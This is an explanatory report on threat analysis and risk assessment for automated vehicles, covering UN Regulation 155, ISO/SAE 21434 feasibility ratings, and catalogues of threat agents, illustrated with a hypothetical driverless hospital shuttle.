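# Threat agents and likelihood estimation in risk assessment for automated vehicles

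## What is an attack likelihood, and who has to estimate it?

Road vehicles depend on computers, and most new ones exchange data with the outside world while driving. Someone who gains control of those computers can steal the vehicle, track its passengers or, at worst, make it crash. Before a new model goes on sale, its maker therefore carries out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers list the harm attackers could do through the vehicle's electronics, trace how they could do it and decide which attacks to protect against. That decision depends partly on the attack likelihood, which is the probability that someone will try a given attack and succeed within a given period.

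Risk in engineering usually combines this likelihood with impact, the size of the harm if the attack succeeds. Considering only one of the two is misleading. A prank that silences the car radio may happen often but do little harm. An attack that drives a bus into a crowd would be terrible, but a manufacturer that spent its whole security budget on preventing it, without asking whether anybody could or would do it, might leave its vehicles vulnerable to ordinary car thieves.

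### Automated vehicles and the ways into them

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that performs the whole driving task itself, at least under set conditions. SAE International, an association of engineers, grades automation in six levels. At level 0, the human does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2, the vehicle helps with steering, speed or both while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 vehicle drives itself under set conditions, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 vehicle doesn't need a human to take over as long as it stays within its conditions, such as a mapped district in fair weather. A level 5 vehicle would drive itself everywhere. In this report, only vehicles at levels 3 to 5 count as automated.

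People still have a role at level 4. *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator, on board or in a remote control room, who can guide a level 4 vehicle to a safe state after an attack on its sensors. A level 5 vehicle would have to reach a safe state without an operator's help.

A level 4 shuttle might carry passengers between a railway station and a hospital with no driver on board. Its sensors (cameras, radar, laser scanners and a satellite-positioning receiver) take in whatever reaches them, including signals sent by an attacker. An internal wired network carries braking and steering commands between many small computers, and a device that can write to that network can imitate those commands. A mobile connection links the shuttle to company servers that monitor it and send it software updates. How far an attack spreads depends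 on how the attacker gets in. An attacker with a roadside radio transmitter can reach nearby vehicles, while one who steals the maker's update-signing keys could reach every vehicle of that model.

Annex 5 of *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the binding cybersecurity rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), lists all these ways in. It also lists less technical ones, such as an employee who abuses their access to a server or an owner who is tricked into loading malicious software.

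### The steps of a TARA

Most of the industry takes its method from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International. Its TARA is more a set of modules than a fixed sequence. For example, *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) puts the impact rating before the analysis of attack paths, while Benyahya and colleagues put it after. The second order is easier to follow with an example, which here is an attacker who sends the shuttle false satellite-positioning signals.

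Engineers first define the boundary of the function under study. For the shuttle, this includes the antenna, the receiver, the software that merges satellite positions with other sensor data, and the link to the driving computer. They also write down their assumptions, such as that the depot is locked and that the receiver's maker has kept its design private. These assumptions can strongly affect the likelihood estimate, because an attack may look difficult only if the depot stays locked.

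Engineers next identify the assets, meaning anything of value that an attacker could compromise. They pair each asset with the property that needs protection: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered it) or availability (it is there when the vehicle needs it). Here the asset is the shuttle's estimate of its own position, and the property is mainly integrity.

The engineers derive damage scenarios from the loss of that property. ISO/SAE define a damage scenario as an adverse consequence that involves a vehicle or its functions and affects a road user. In the first scenario, the shuttle's estimated position is two metres too far left, so it steers right and mounts the pavement outside the hospital. In another, the estimated position jumps around so much that the shuttle stops and blocks the road.

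A threat scenario describes the cause. Here, somebody transmits false positioning signals and the receiver accepts them, so the position estimate loses its integrity. Teams find threat scenarios through discussion among specialists or by working through a checklist such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six types, including spoofing (impersonation). They are unlikely to miss this one, because UNECE's Annex 5 gives impersonated satellite-positioning messages as an example.

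The attack path is the sequence of steps by which an attacker would bring this about. On one path, the attacker buys a programmable radio transmitter, gets software that generates counterfeit signals, follows the shuttle in a car, drowns out the faint genuine signals, and then shifts the false position slowly enough that the other sensors raise no alarm. On another, the attacker sneaks into the depot at night and hides a small transmitter on the roof. Engineers can look for attack paths by working down from the attacker's goal, often with a tree diagram of alternatives, or up from weaknesses they already know about.

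Engineers then make two ratings. For impact, they grade each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The shuttle on the pavement is mainly a safety matter. The blocked road is an operational one, but it also becomes a safety matter if an ambulance needs to pass.

Attack feasibility is a rating of very low, low, medium or high for how easy an attack path would be to carry out. The ISO/SAE standard leaves the rating method open and offers three examples, the most detailed of which adds up points for the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. Breier and Hou report that when several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example is to take the highest rating among them, which makes sense because an attacker can choose the easiest path.

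Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), usually through a risk matrix, a table with impact along one side and feasibility along the other. Companies may draw up their own matrix or use a formula instead. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, observe that the standard covers what to do but not how, so each company must decide what the grades mean and how to assign them. A 3 from one company may therefore not equal a 3 from another. The values only rank risks, so a 4 does not mean twice the risk of a 2.

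The last step is treatment, for which the maker has four options. It can avoid the risk, here by designing a shuttle that doesn't use satellite positioning. It can reduce the risk by checking every satellite position against wheel speed and laser scans. It can share the risk with another company through a contract, or retain it, which means accepting it. A maker that shares a risk, or retains it based on an assumption, records its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. An example is "A control-room operator would notice the drift in time", which should be checked periodically.

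### Deliberate and accidental harm

The shuttle could also mount the pavement without an attacker, for example if a solder joint in the receiver cracks or a programming error shifts the calculated position by two metres. Engineers assess such causes in a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the procedure set out in the functional safety standard ISO 26262. According to Benyahya and colleagues, a HARA addresses accidental harm, whereas a TARA addresses harm that malicious attackers intend.

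The two procedures overlap on consequences. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain, the safety part of the impact rating in a TARA has to come from ISO 26262, so an injury should weigh the same in both analyses. They differ in how engineers can estimate the likelihood of what causes the injury. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for certain hardware failures, and engineers can run thousands of identical receivers and count how many fail, but they can't measure the likelihood of an attack this way.

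### Who has to do the work

In many countries the law makes the vehicle's manufacturer responsible for this estimate. Countries that apply Regulation 155 make cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before sale. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit, which nearly all of them now have. The United States is not a party to the 1958 agreement behind this system, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

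Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to perform an "exhaustive risk assessment" of the vehicle type, including its interactions with external systems. The approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this or has left out any of the threats in Annex 5. The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cyber security management system, meaning the company's processes for finding and handling such risks. After the sale, the manufacturer must keep the risk assessment current and report to the authority at least once a year, including on new attacks.

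The ratings also affect what the authority tests. Its testers check a sample of the defences on a real vehicle, and UNECE tells them to concentrate on the risks assessed as high, though not exclusively. If an attack's likelihood is rated too low, the manufacturer may therefore protect less against it, and the testers may have less reason to check those defences.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. They must identify the risks their suppliers introduce and pass security requirements down to those suppliers. Customers can also introduce risks, since a transport company may well run the shuttle from its own workstations, and an attacker who breaks into one of them could send the shuttle requests that look genuine. In April 2026 the United Kingdom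 pointed out to a UN task force that Regulation 155 obliges manufacturers to manage risks from suppliers but does not specify how they should manage risks from operators. The British proposal would have manufacturers identify these risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

Regulation 155 is in force, and its latest supplement, the third, dates from January 2025. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote is due in March 2027 on a fourth supplement, which would clarify the regulation's scope.

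In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expects them to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will then have to show that the driving system "poses no unreasonable risk", and Regulation 155 will still apply to these vehicles.

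UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment but leaves the method open, so ISO/SAE 21434 is less binding than people often suppose. Benyahya and colleagues write that the UN regulations mandate a TARA with reference to the standard, but Regulation 155 mentions it in a footnote, beside two safety standards, as an example of what the authorities' staff should know about. ISO/SAE describe its use as entirely voluntary, but ISO also calls it an increasingly de facto requirement. A manufacturer that ignored it would have to persuade the authority that another method was as good.

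Following the standard does not meet the whole legal duty, however. It applies to the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles whose development or modification began after its publication in August 2021, and it excludes prototypes. It also excludes company servers, which Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to consider. Krzeszewski, who helps to lead the working group, reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025) that the second edition will keep the same scope and refer to other standards for external systems. Work on it was to start in 2026 and last three years or more, so the 2021 edition should stay current until about 2029.

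### Ease, probability and frequency

Neither document contains the likelihood that this account began with. UNECE defines risk as the "potential" that a threat will exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm, and attaches no figure to it. ISO/SAE express risk in terms of impact and attack feasibility, and define feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack path. This gives engineers a grade of difficulty where they would expect a probability.

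| Quantity | Question it answers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Attack feasibility | How easy would this attack be? | A grade from very low to high, with no time period |
| Likelihood | How probable is it that somebody tries it and succeeds? | A probability for a stated period |
| Failure rate | How often does a part break? | Expected failures per hour of operation |

An attack's ease and its probability can differ greatly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose attackers try a certain attack on the shuttle *a* times a year on average, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then *a* × *p*, and if the attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate, the probability of at least one success in *T* years is 1 − e^(−*apT*).

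In one invented case, false positioning signals work nine times in ten, but somebody tries them on a given shuttle only once in a thousand years, which gives 0.0009 successful attacks a year. In another, an attack on the shuttle's payment system works only once in fifty attempts, but thieves try it five times a year, which gives 0.1 successful attacks a year, about a hundred times as many. A feasibility rating would still put the first attack well above the second. The rating helps to estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and perhaps helps a little with *a*, the number of attempts a year, since easy attacks tempt more people, but it is not enough to determine *a*.

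A failure rate differs from *a* × *p*, although both are counts of events over time. Failure rates, including the best-known figure in vehicle safety, one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours, describe parts that break by chance, largely independently of one another. Attackers choose when to act, learn from each other's successes and may strike a whole fleet on the same afternoon.

Even specialists confuse feasibility with likelihood. Abouelnaga and Jakobs correctly describe the feasibility rating as a measure of effort, but call the same quantity the "likelihood" of the attack path when they discuss the risk value. Strictly speaking, UNECE and ISO/SAE do not require anyone to estimate how probable an attack is, so anyone who reads "high" in a TARA as "probable" is assuming a value for *a* that no engineer wrote down.

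## Who might attack an automated vehicle?

How often anyone tries a given attack depends on who is around to try it. A threat agent is a person, group or state that might attack, described by motive, resources, skill and access. Security teams write these descriptions down so that engineers don't each assume a different attacker. An engineer who pictures a bored student with a laptop will worry about different parts of the hospital shuttle than one who pictures an extortion gang. Some teams start with types of people, such as spies and vandals, while others start with where an attacker works from or how long an attacker can spend with one circuit board, and each approach misses some attackers.

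### Intel's library of attackers

Later automotive work borrowed a catalogue of attackers developed by the chip maker Intel. In 2005, Intel's security staff looked for existing definitions of attackers and found none detailed enough. Casey (2007) recounts in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* that people understood even the word "spy" in different ways, "hacker" could mean almost any intruder, and project teams kept renegotiating their definitions halfway through an assessment. Nearly two dozen specialists, including some from law enforcement and government security agencies, put hundreds of hours into the new catalogue.

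Eight attributes describe each threat agent. Intent is hostile or not, and access is internal or external. Outcome is what the agent hopes to achieve, such as theft or a rival's embarrassment. Limits are how far the agent will go in breaking the law. Resources range from those of a lone individual to those of a government. Skill ranges from none to "adept", which means able to invent attacks as well as copy them. Objective is whether the agent copies, takes, damages or destroys the asset. Visibility is whether the agent hides the attack, hides only their identity, or hides neither.

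The "mobster", for example, is an outsider who wants to steal valuables, ignores the law, commands an organisation, employs adept people and conceals who is behind the theft. Three agents mean no harm: the reckless employee, the untrained employee and the business partner who protects confidential data poorly. Casey gives the total as 22 agents in his text, but his tables list 21.

He advises risk managers to work out which attributes an attacker would need and only then look for agents who have them. People who start from a name overlook less obvious candidates because they have fixed ideas about who fits it. Suppose an attack on the shuttle needs ten minutes alone with its wiring. A team that starts from the word "hacker" may think of somebody far away and overlook a disgruntled employee at the depot, who could get that access.

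Casey also warns of a "TV news effect", in which the attackers who get the most publicity seem the most threatening and so receive too much of the budget. To counter this, Intel rated each agent's current activity from low to high and reviewed the ratings every six months, using government and industry reports and, where possible, its own records, such as help-desk logs of mistakes by untrained staff. Intel kept the ratings confidential. One manufacturing group at the company estimated that the library had cut the time for a risk assessment by 30 percent, mostly because people no longer argued about definitions. That is evidence that the library made assessments faster and more consistent, but it doesn't show whether teams identified the right attackers.

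Intel's *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (2015) explains that the company's staff deliberately left motivation out of the original list and added it only after experience with the library convinced them that it mattered.

The agent library is one of three in a larger procedure, Threat Agent Risk Assessment, which Matthew Rosenquist of Intel published in 2009. Calling the procedure "Intel's method" avoids confusion with the TARA in ISO/SAE 21434. The procedure is meant to narrow an immense number of possible attacks to those most likely to occur, according to Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010). The second library, on methods and objectives, covers what each agent wants and how they usually try to get it. The third, on exposures, covers where the company is vulnerable and what protection each place has and should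 have.

An assessment takes six steps. The team rates the risk that each agent poses in general, then picks out the agents who pose more risk than usual to the project. It writes down what those agents want and which methods they are likely to use. It then looks for weak points that those methods could exploit, which are the likely exposures, and ranks them by the severity of the consequences, according to CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)*. Last, it spends the security budget on the highest-ranked exposures. This order is roughly the reverse of a TARA under ISO/SAE 21434, in which engineers start from the asset and consider the attacker late.

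### An automotive version

*TARA (the Threat Agent Risk Assessment)* (2011), a blog post, points out that users of other risk methods can borrow Intel's libraries of agents and methods. In Sweden, Karahasanovic, Kleberger and Almgren rebuilt all three of Intel's libraries for the connected car in *Adapting Threat Modeling Methods for the Automotive Industry* (2017). By this they meant a car with an internet connection and, in 2017, normally a human driver. They drew on published research, meetings with a few industry experts, and an online survey answered by experts from seven companies, including two major car manufacturers. The Intel manager in charge of the method also helped.

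They removed ten of Intel's agents and added eight: outward sympathiser, hacktivist, cyber vandal, online social hacker, script kiddies (beginners who run other people's attack tools), organised crime, cyber terrorist and car thief. The resulting library has 19 agents, which is consistent with starting from the 21 in Casey's tables. The change was smaller than it appears, because Intel's library already had a thief, a cyber vandal and a mobster.

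Each of the 19 threat agents has Casey's eight attributes (intent, access, outcome, resources, skills, visibility, limits and objective) and a new one, motivation. The researchers also rewrote the possible outcomes to suit cars, and these now include damage to the vehicle, physical harm to the people in it and "15 minutes of fame".

For the methods library, the researchers sorted attacks on vehicles into five broad kinds: theft of personal and business data, denial of service, deliberate manipulation of controls such as steering and brakes, unauthorised physical access, and an "unpredictable" group for the mistakes of people who mean no harm. They expected ransomware to become the main form of denial of service, with an attacker locking the car until the driver pays. They had no real incident reports, so they could not say which agent uses which specific technique. The exposure library ranks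 the ways into the car, with the diagnostic port that workshops use first, Wi-Fi second and the CD player last. The researchers acknowledge that this library is incomplete because it omits the protections that each manufacturer keeps secret.

They then gave every agent two risk levels, one for computer services in general and one for the connected car. Six agents had an elevated risk level. The highest was for the sensationalist, whom Casey had defined as an attention-grabber willing to use any method for notoriety.

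### Why the attention-seeker came top

Karahasanovic and colleagues thought this result matched the record well. The best-known attacks on cars at the time were demonstrations on a Jeep Cherokee, a Tesla Model S, a Nissan electric car and a Chevrolet Corvette, whose brakes hackers disabled by sending text messages to a plug-in insurance device. Researchers had carried out most of the widely discussed attacks to show how insecure vehicles were. Karahasanovic and colleagues concede that these researchers may not have sought fame, but argue that they certainly gained it and that this has to count. The same reasoning explains why their sensationalist has more skill and resources than Intel's, since an amateur could hardly take control of somebody else's car from a distance.

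The match between the ranking and the published record is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers publish their successful attacks while car thieves keep quiet about theirs, so the record was bound to be full of researchers. The experts who answered the survey had presumably seen the same headlines, which closely fits Casey's warning about the TV news effect. If the sensationalist's raised skill and resources also fed into the risk level, the method itself produced part of the agreement.

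The ranking still has some practical value. People with worse intentions can learn a technique from a demonstration that makes the news, so a manufacturer that prepares for researchers also prepares for some of their imitators. But the ranking does not show that attention-seekers were the people most likely to hurt a passenger.

A manufacturer can learn from a survey of this kind which attackers informed people worry about, and these may include one its own engineers had forgotten, but it can't learn how many attackers there are. With only seven companies involved, one or two different answers could reorder agents whose scores are close. The researchers also did a laboratory test on a circuit board running the software for a car's interior lights. The test confirmed technical weaknesses they had found with STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, but did not check the ranking of agents. Karahasanovic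 and colleagues offered their libraries as a general starting point for each manufacturer to refine internally with its own confidential data.

### Attackers by motive

Eight years earlier, another group had judged the attention-seeker quite differently. EVITA was a research project co-funded by the European Commission, with BMW, Bosch and Continental among its partners, and its staff wrote "dark-side scenarios" about what could go wrong once cars exchanged data with each other and with the road. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, name five groups of attackers:

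- dishonest drivers, who want to avoid payments or get through traffic faster
- hackers, who want a reputation
- criminals and terrorists, who want money or want to hurt people
- dishonest organisations, which want to profile drivers, spy on competitors or sabotage their products
- "rogue states", which want to damage another country's economy

They considered what each attacker would gain and expected money to be the motive behind most attacks. They reasoned that a hacker who wants a reputation does no real harm just by publishing a break-in, unless the flaw turns out to be very hard or impossible to fix. They wrote this years before the demonstrations that influenced the 2017 survey.

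Asking that question identifies attackers that a list of types might miss. In one scenario, a driver poses as an emergency vehicle to turn the traffic lights ahead green. In another, a fraudster makes somebody else's car brake suddenly to cause a collision and claim compensation. The analysis also includes insurers and police, because both would like a record of where a car has been and how its owner drives, though some of their uses would be lawful. It includes an attack meant to injure the driver, but Ruddle and colleagues call this "not necessarily the most important attack" and suggest it comes to mind first because it is the most spectacular.

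They set mass terrorism aside for a separate study, partly because the technology would take a long time to spread and partly because terrorists differ from other attackers. Terrorists would probably aim for many victims, may sacrifice their own members, often want public credit, and care little about cost. An estimate that treats expensive attacks as unlikely therefore suits fraudsters much better than terrorists.

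### Attackers by position

Between 2021 and 2024, the French research project PRISSMA drew up a list of seven threat agents for automated transport systems that use artificial intelligence. *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues, defines each agent by the interfaces the attacker can reach and the access rights the attacker holds, and leaves out motive. Three of the agents work remotely. One sends or intercepts radio signals, including satellite positioning, another uses rogue equipment to send false traffic messages, and the third attacks over the internet. Two more, a rogue user and a rogue administrator, have legitimate accounts. The other two are an attacker connected to the vehicle's internal network and an attacker at the roadside.

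Roadside attackers matter more for an automated vehicle than for an ordinary car. They change what the vehicle's sensors perceive without touching the vehicle or its software, for instance by dazzling a camera or by painting over a sign, which may take only a tin of paint.

The rogue user is a large category because driverless transport has many legitimate users. The project's list of them has eleven entries, including passengers, workshop staff, remote administrators, ticket inspectors, traffic managers and developers of the driving software. Any of them could misuse their access or lose a password to an attacker.

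For every piece of data and every function in the system, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues noted which attacks each of these seven agents could attempt. The main concern for the shuttle's satellite position is the radio attacker or somebody at the roadside. The internet attacker, the rogue user and the rogue administrator could attack its remote control. The project's experts then decided which threats needed newly designed tests, which needed only an ordinary audit and which to leave out. They describe these decisions as educated estimates made without formulas.

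A list like this makes it hard to overlook a way of attacking the vehicle, and analysts do not have to guess an attacker's motives. But it counts a student and an intelligence service with the same transmitter as one agent, although the intelligence service may have years to refine the attack and the student may lose interest within days.

### Attackers by access to a component

Breier and Hou narrow the description further, to people who want to attack a single electronic part. They cover hardware attacks, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its supply voltage so that it skips a security check. Whether such an attack is credible depends on who can get hold of the part, for how long, and whether the part must still work afterwards. Breier and Hou give each of their five attacker profiles a window of opportunity, which grades how easily and for how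 long the attacker can access the target.

| Profile | Access to the part | Window of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or keeper | Own vehicle for as long as they like, and can buy spare parts | Unlimited |
| Workshop | Authorised access for hours or days, with tools at hand | Moderate |
| Unauthorised third party | Somebody else's vehicle for minutes to hours | Difficult |
| Analyst with a spare unit | The same type of part, bought on the parts market and studied in a laboratory | Unlimited |
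| Remote attacker | None, apart from whatever the attacker's software can reach inside the vehicle | Depends on the network connection |

A fleet's manufacturer should worry most about the analyst. Suppose all the shuttles share one secret key in their communication computers. A thief in the depot at night would have to remove a computer, extract the key and put everything back before morning. An analyst can buy the same computer from a breaker's yard and spend months on it without going near a shuttle. On a scale that adds up points for difficulty, choosing one profile over the other can change the same attack's score by ten points, enough to change its rating.

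The owner is easy to overlook as an attacker. Breier and Hou explain that ISO/SAE 21434 rates the harm to road users, so an owner who tampers with their own vehicle seems to be out of scope, because any harm they suffer is their own fault. This reasoning fails whenever the harm reaches others, as it does when the owner defeats a speed limiter, disables a safety monitor or falsifies an odometer. It also fails if the manufacturer has added its own losses to the impact categories, which the standard allows.

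The other reason is that the catalogues began with Intel's library, which Intel wrote to protect property it owned and kept on its own premises. The owner was the defender and so could not also be an attacker. A vehicle maker, however, sells its product, with all the electronics, to a customer who may have reasons to change them. None of the 21 agents in Casey's tables is a customer, and neither is any of the eight that Karahasanovic and colleagues added, so their 19 agents for the connected car do not include the car's owner. The EVITA scenarios do include the owner. Ruddle and colleagues suggest that, after an accident, an owner might alter the stored data to hide that they were speeding or following too closely, or make the software look out of date so that the vendor is blamed.

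The owner of a driverless fleet is usually a company, which may have its own workshop, spare parts and a commercial reason to tamper with its vehicles. For example, it might tamper with a safety monitor that keeps stopping its shuttles for plastic bags, which would put passengers and pedestrians at risk.

### Who might attack a driverless fleet

The next table applies these descriptions to a fleet of driverless shuttles or delivery vehicles. The targets in the last column are judgements because PRISSMA's list doesn't include motives and the other lists describe driver-operated cars or single components.

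| Agent | Motive | Resources | Access | Likely target in a driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Resale of vehicles, parts or cargo | One person or a small team with ready-made tools | Minutes to hours beside a parked vehicle | Door locks, cargo, sensors worth reselling |
| Owner | Lower running costs, or escaping blame after a crash | A workshop and spare parts | Unlimited | Speed limiter, safety monitor, crash records |
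| Criminal group | Ransom, fraud, sale of data | An organisation that can hire experts | Remote, through bought spare units or through a planted employee | Fleet control servers, payment data, update-signing keys |
| Insider | Grievance or money; sometimes only carelessness | Inside knowledge and a valid login | Authorised | Remote control, software updates, access records |
| Activist or vandal | Publicity for a cause, or a thrill | One person or a loose group, often with little equipment | Mostly from the roadside | Cameras and other sensors, road signs, blocked routes |
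| Researcher | Reputation, or getting a flaw fixed | High skill and plenty of time | Bought vehicles and parts, then remote | Whatever makes a convincing demonstration, above all steering and brakes |
| State | Espionage or disruption | Very large | Remote, through suppliers or through insiders | Location data, or the whole fleet at once |

These agents do not always act alone, and a TARA that rates them one at a time can miss the threat they pose together. Casey describes crime organisations that recruit employees of a target company or plant their own people there, which gives an outside group an insider's login. Thieves can also use published research. According to Breier and Hou, the first person to break a family of chips may need weeks or months to learn how it behaves, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment.

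## How does ISO/SAE 21434 turn an attacker's capability into a rating?

An engineer who has described an attacker's skill, resources and access still has to convert that description into one of four attack feasibility grades. Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 offers three optional example approaches. The first adds up points for the effort an attack takes, the second uses a formula from a scoring system for software flaws, and the third is based only on how close the attacker must get. All three grade the attack path rather than the attacker, based on what the path would demand of anyone who tried it, and motive is not a factor.

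### Adding up the attacker's effort

Attack potential is a score for the effort an attack needs, with higher scores for harder attacks. ISO/SAE took the idea from ISO/IEC 18045, the method laboratories follow to certify the security of IT products under the international Common Criteria scheme. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) lists smartcards, digital tachographs (which record lorry drivers' time at the wheel) and smart meters among those products. A laboratory that finds a way into a smartcard scores the effort the attack took. The card fails if attackers of the strength it is supposed to withstand could have carried out the attack.

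The laboratory tests a finished card, but engineers doing a TARA may have only a design. Breier and Hou point out that the time and equipment an attack needs depend on details of the finished part that no architecture drawing shows. So the engineers have to assume some of those details.

They score five factors. These are the example values in Annex G:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
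| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

Elapsed time is the time needed to find a weakness, work out how to exploit it and carry out the attack. Engineers estimate it from what experts know at the time of the rating, so the score can fall if someone later publishes a method.

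Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain the levels of the other factors. A layman has no special knowledge. A proficient attacker is familiar with the system's security behaviour, and an expert also knows the algorithms, the hardware, the tools and the usual attack techniques. "Multiple experts" applies when the attack needs experts from different fields. Restricted knowledge is information that organisations share with each other, such as a supplier's manual. Confidential knowledge stays inside one organisation, and only a few individuals have strictly confidential knowledge.

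The window of opportunity combines the length of access with the number of specimens the attacker must reach. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, it is easy if the attack needs no more than a day and ten targets, moderate up to a month and a hundred targets, and difficult beyond that. Standard equipment is what the attacker already has, specialised equipment is what the attacker can get without much trouble, and bespoke equipment has to be made specially.

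The engineers add up the five numbers and look up the total to find the rating. ISO/IEC 18045 has five bands, but ISO/SAE 21434 has four grades because it merges the two bands for the easiest attacks.

| Total | Attack potential needed (ISO/IEC 18045) | Attack feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
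| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

In smartcard certification, a "high" rating means that an attack is hard to carry out, whereas in ISO/SAE 21434 it means that the attack is easy.

Totals range from 0 to 57, and time can add more points than any other factor. Going from one month to six adds 13 points, more than the whole range of the knowledge scale. An attack that takes five weeks gets 17 points for time alone, which is enough to lower its feasibility rating from high to medium, and no other factor can do that by itself.

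Breier and Hou describe how smartcard certifiers score the effort of inventing an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on another card. ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out this distinction, so a TARA has only one elapsed time. If a laboratory needs five months to invent an attack that a thief can then repeat in ten minutes, the engineers have to decide whether to score the elapsed time as 17 or 0. For attacks on hardware, Breier and Hou advise scoring the effort of repeating the attack, because vehicles stay in service for well over a decade and the method will probably become known.

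The point values are only examples, but people tend to keep them. *SoK* (2024, appendix), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicle cameras, uses attack potential, one of the three approaches, and takes its window-of-opportunity values directly from the standard.

### A formula from software security

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a scheme that security teams use to grade flaws in software. Annex G borrows only the part of it that measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw:

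E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

E is the exploitability score and the four letters stand for weights. Version 3.1 of CVSS sets them as follows.

| Weight | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| V, attack vector | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; adjacent 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| C, attack complexity | Whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
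| P, privileges required | What access rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| U, user interaction | Whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

Scores can range from 0.12 to 3.89. The four grades divide that range equally: very low up to 1.05, low up to 1.99, medium up to 2.95 and high above that.

Because the weights are multiplied together, the attacker's position limits the rating. Breier and Hou calculate that E can reach 3.89 for a network attack but only 2.84 for an adjacent one, 2.52 for a local one and 0.91 for one that needs physical contact. Every physical attack is therefore rated very low, even if it is trivial once the attacker has the part. A path gets a high rating only if it runs over a network, has low complexity and needs neither privileges nor anyone's help, which is true of one of the 48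 possible combinations of weights.

Rating a weakness with CVSS takes only four choices, which makes it convenient when there are many weaknesses to rate. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) proposes attaching CVSS ratings to reusable pieces of attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways an attacker could reach a goal.

### Distance alone

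The attack-vector approach keeps the attacker's position and discards the rest.

| Attack vector | Example | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Over the mobile phone network, from anywhere | High |
| Adjacent | Over Bluetooth, from nearby | Medium |
| Local | Through a USB stick or memory card | Low |
| Physical | By opening a component | Very low |

Engineers can do this at the start of a project, before anyone has chosen a chip. Annex H of the standard works through the example of a headlamp system, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) uses as a case study. The car's navigation computer has Bluetooth and mobile connections, and a gateway links it to the network that carries the "lamps on" command. An attacker who takes over the navigation computer could forge that command and switch off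 the headlamps at night, causing the driver to hit a tree.

If rated only by the attacker's distance, the attack's feasibility is medium over Bluetooth and high over the mobile connection. Under this method, a manufacturer could lower the high rating only by removing the mobile connection, not by hardening its software.

### One attack, three ratings

The three approaches can give completely different ratings to the same attack path. Suppose attackers want to take over the hospital shuttle's mobile unit, the computer that handles its connection to the company's servers, and from there reach the steering. Engineers judge that this would take up to six months and several experts, say one in mobile networks, one in embedded software and one in vehicle electronics. The attackers need restricted knowledge, perhaps a manual that the unit's supplier shares with vehicle makers. They can reach the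 unit at any hour over the mobile network, and they need only ordinary computers.

To calculate attack potential, the engineers add 17 for the time, 8 for the experts, 3 for the manual, 0 for the unlimited window and 0 for the equipment. The total is 28, so they rate the path's attack feasibility as very low.

For CVSS, they choose a network vector, high complexity, no privileges and no user interaction:

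E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 2.22

The score is just above the 2.00 threshold, so the path is rated medium. In CVSS, the closest match for half a year's work by a team of specialists is "high complexity", which would carry the same weight for an attack that merely depended on lucky timing.

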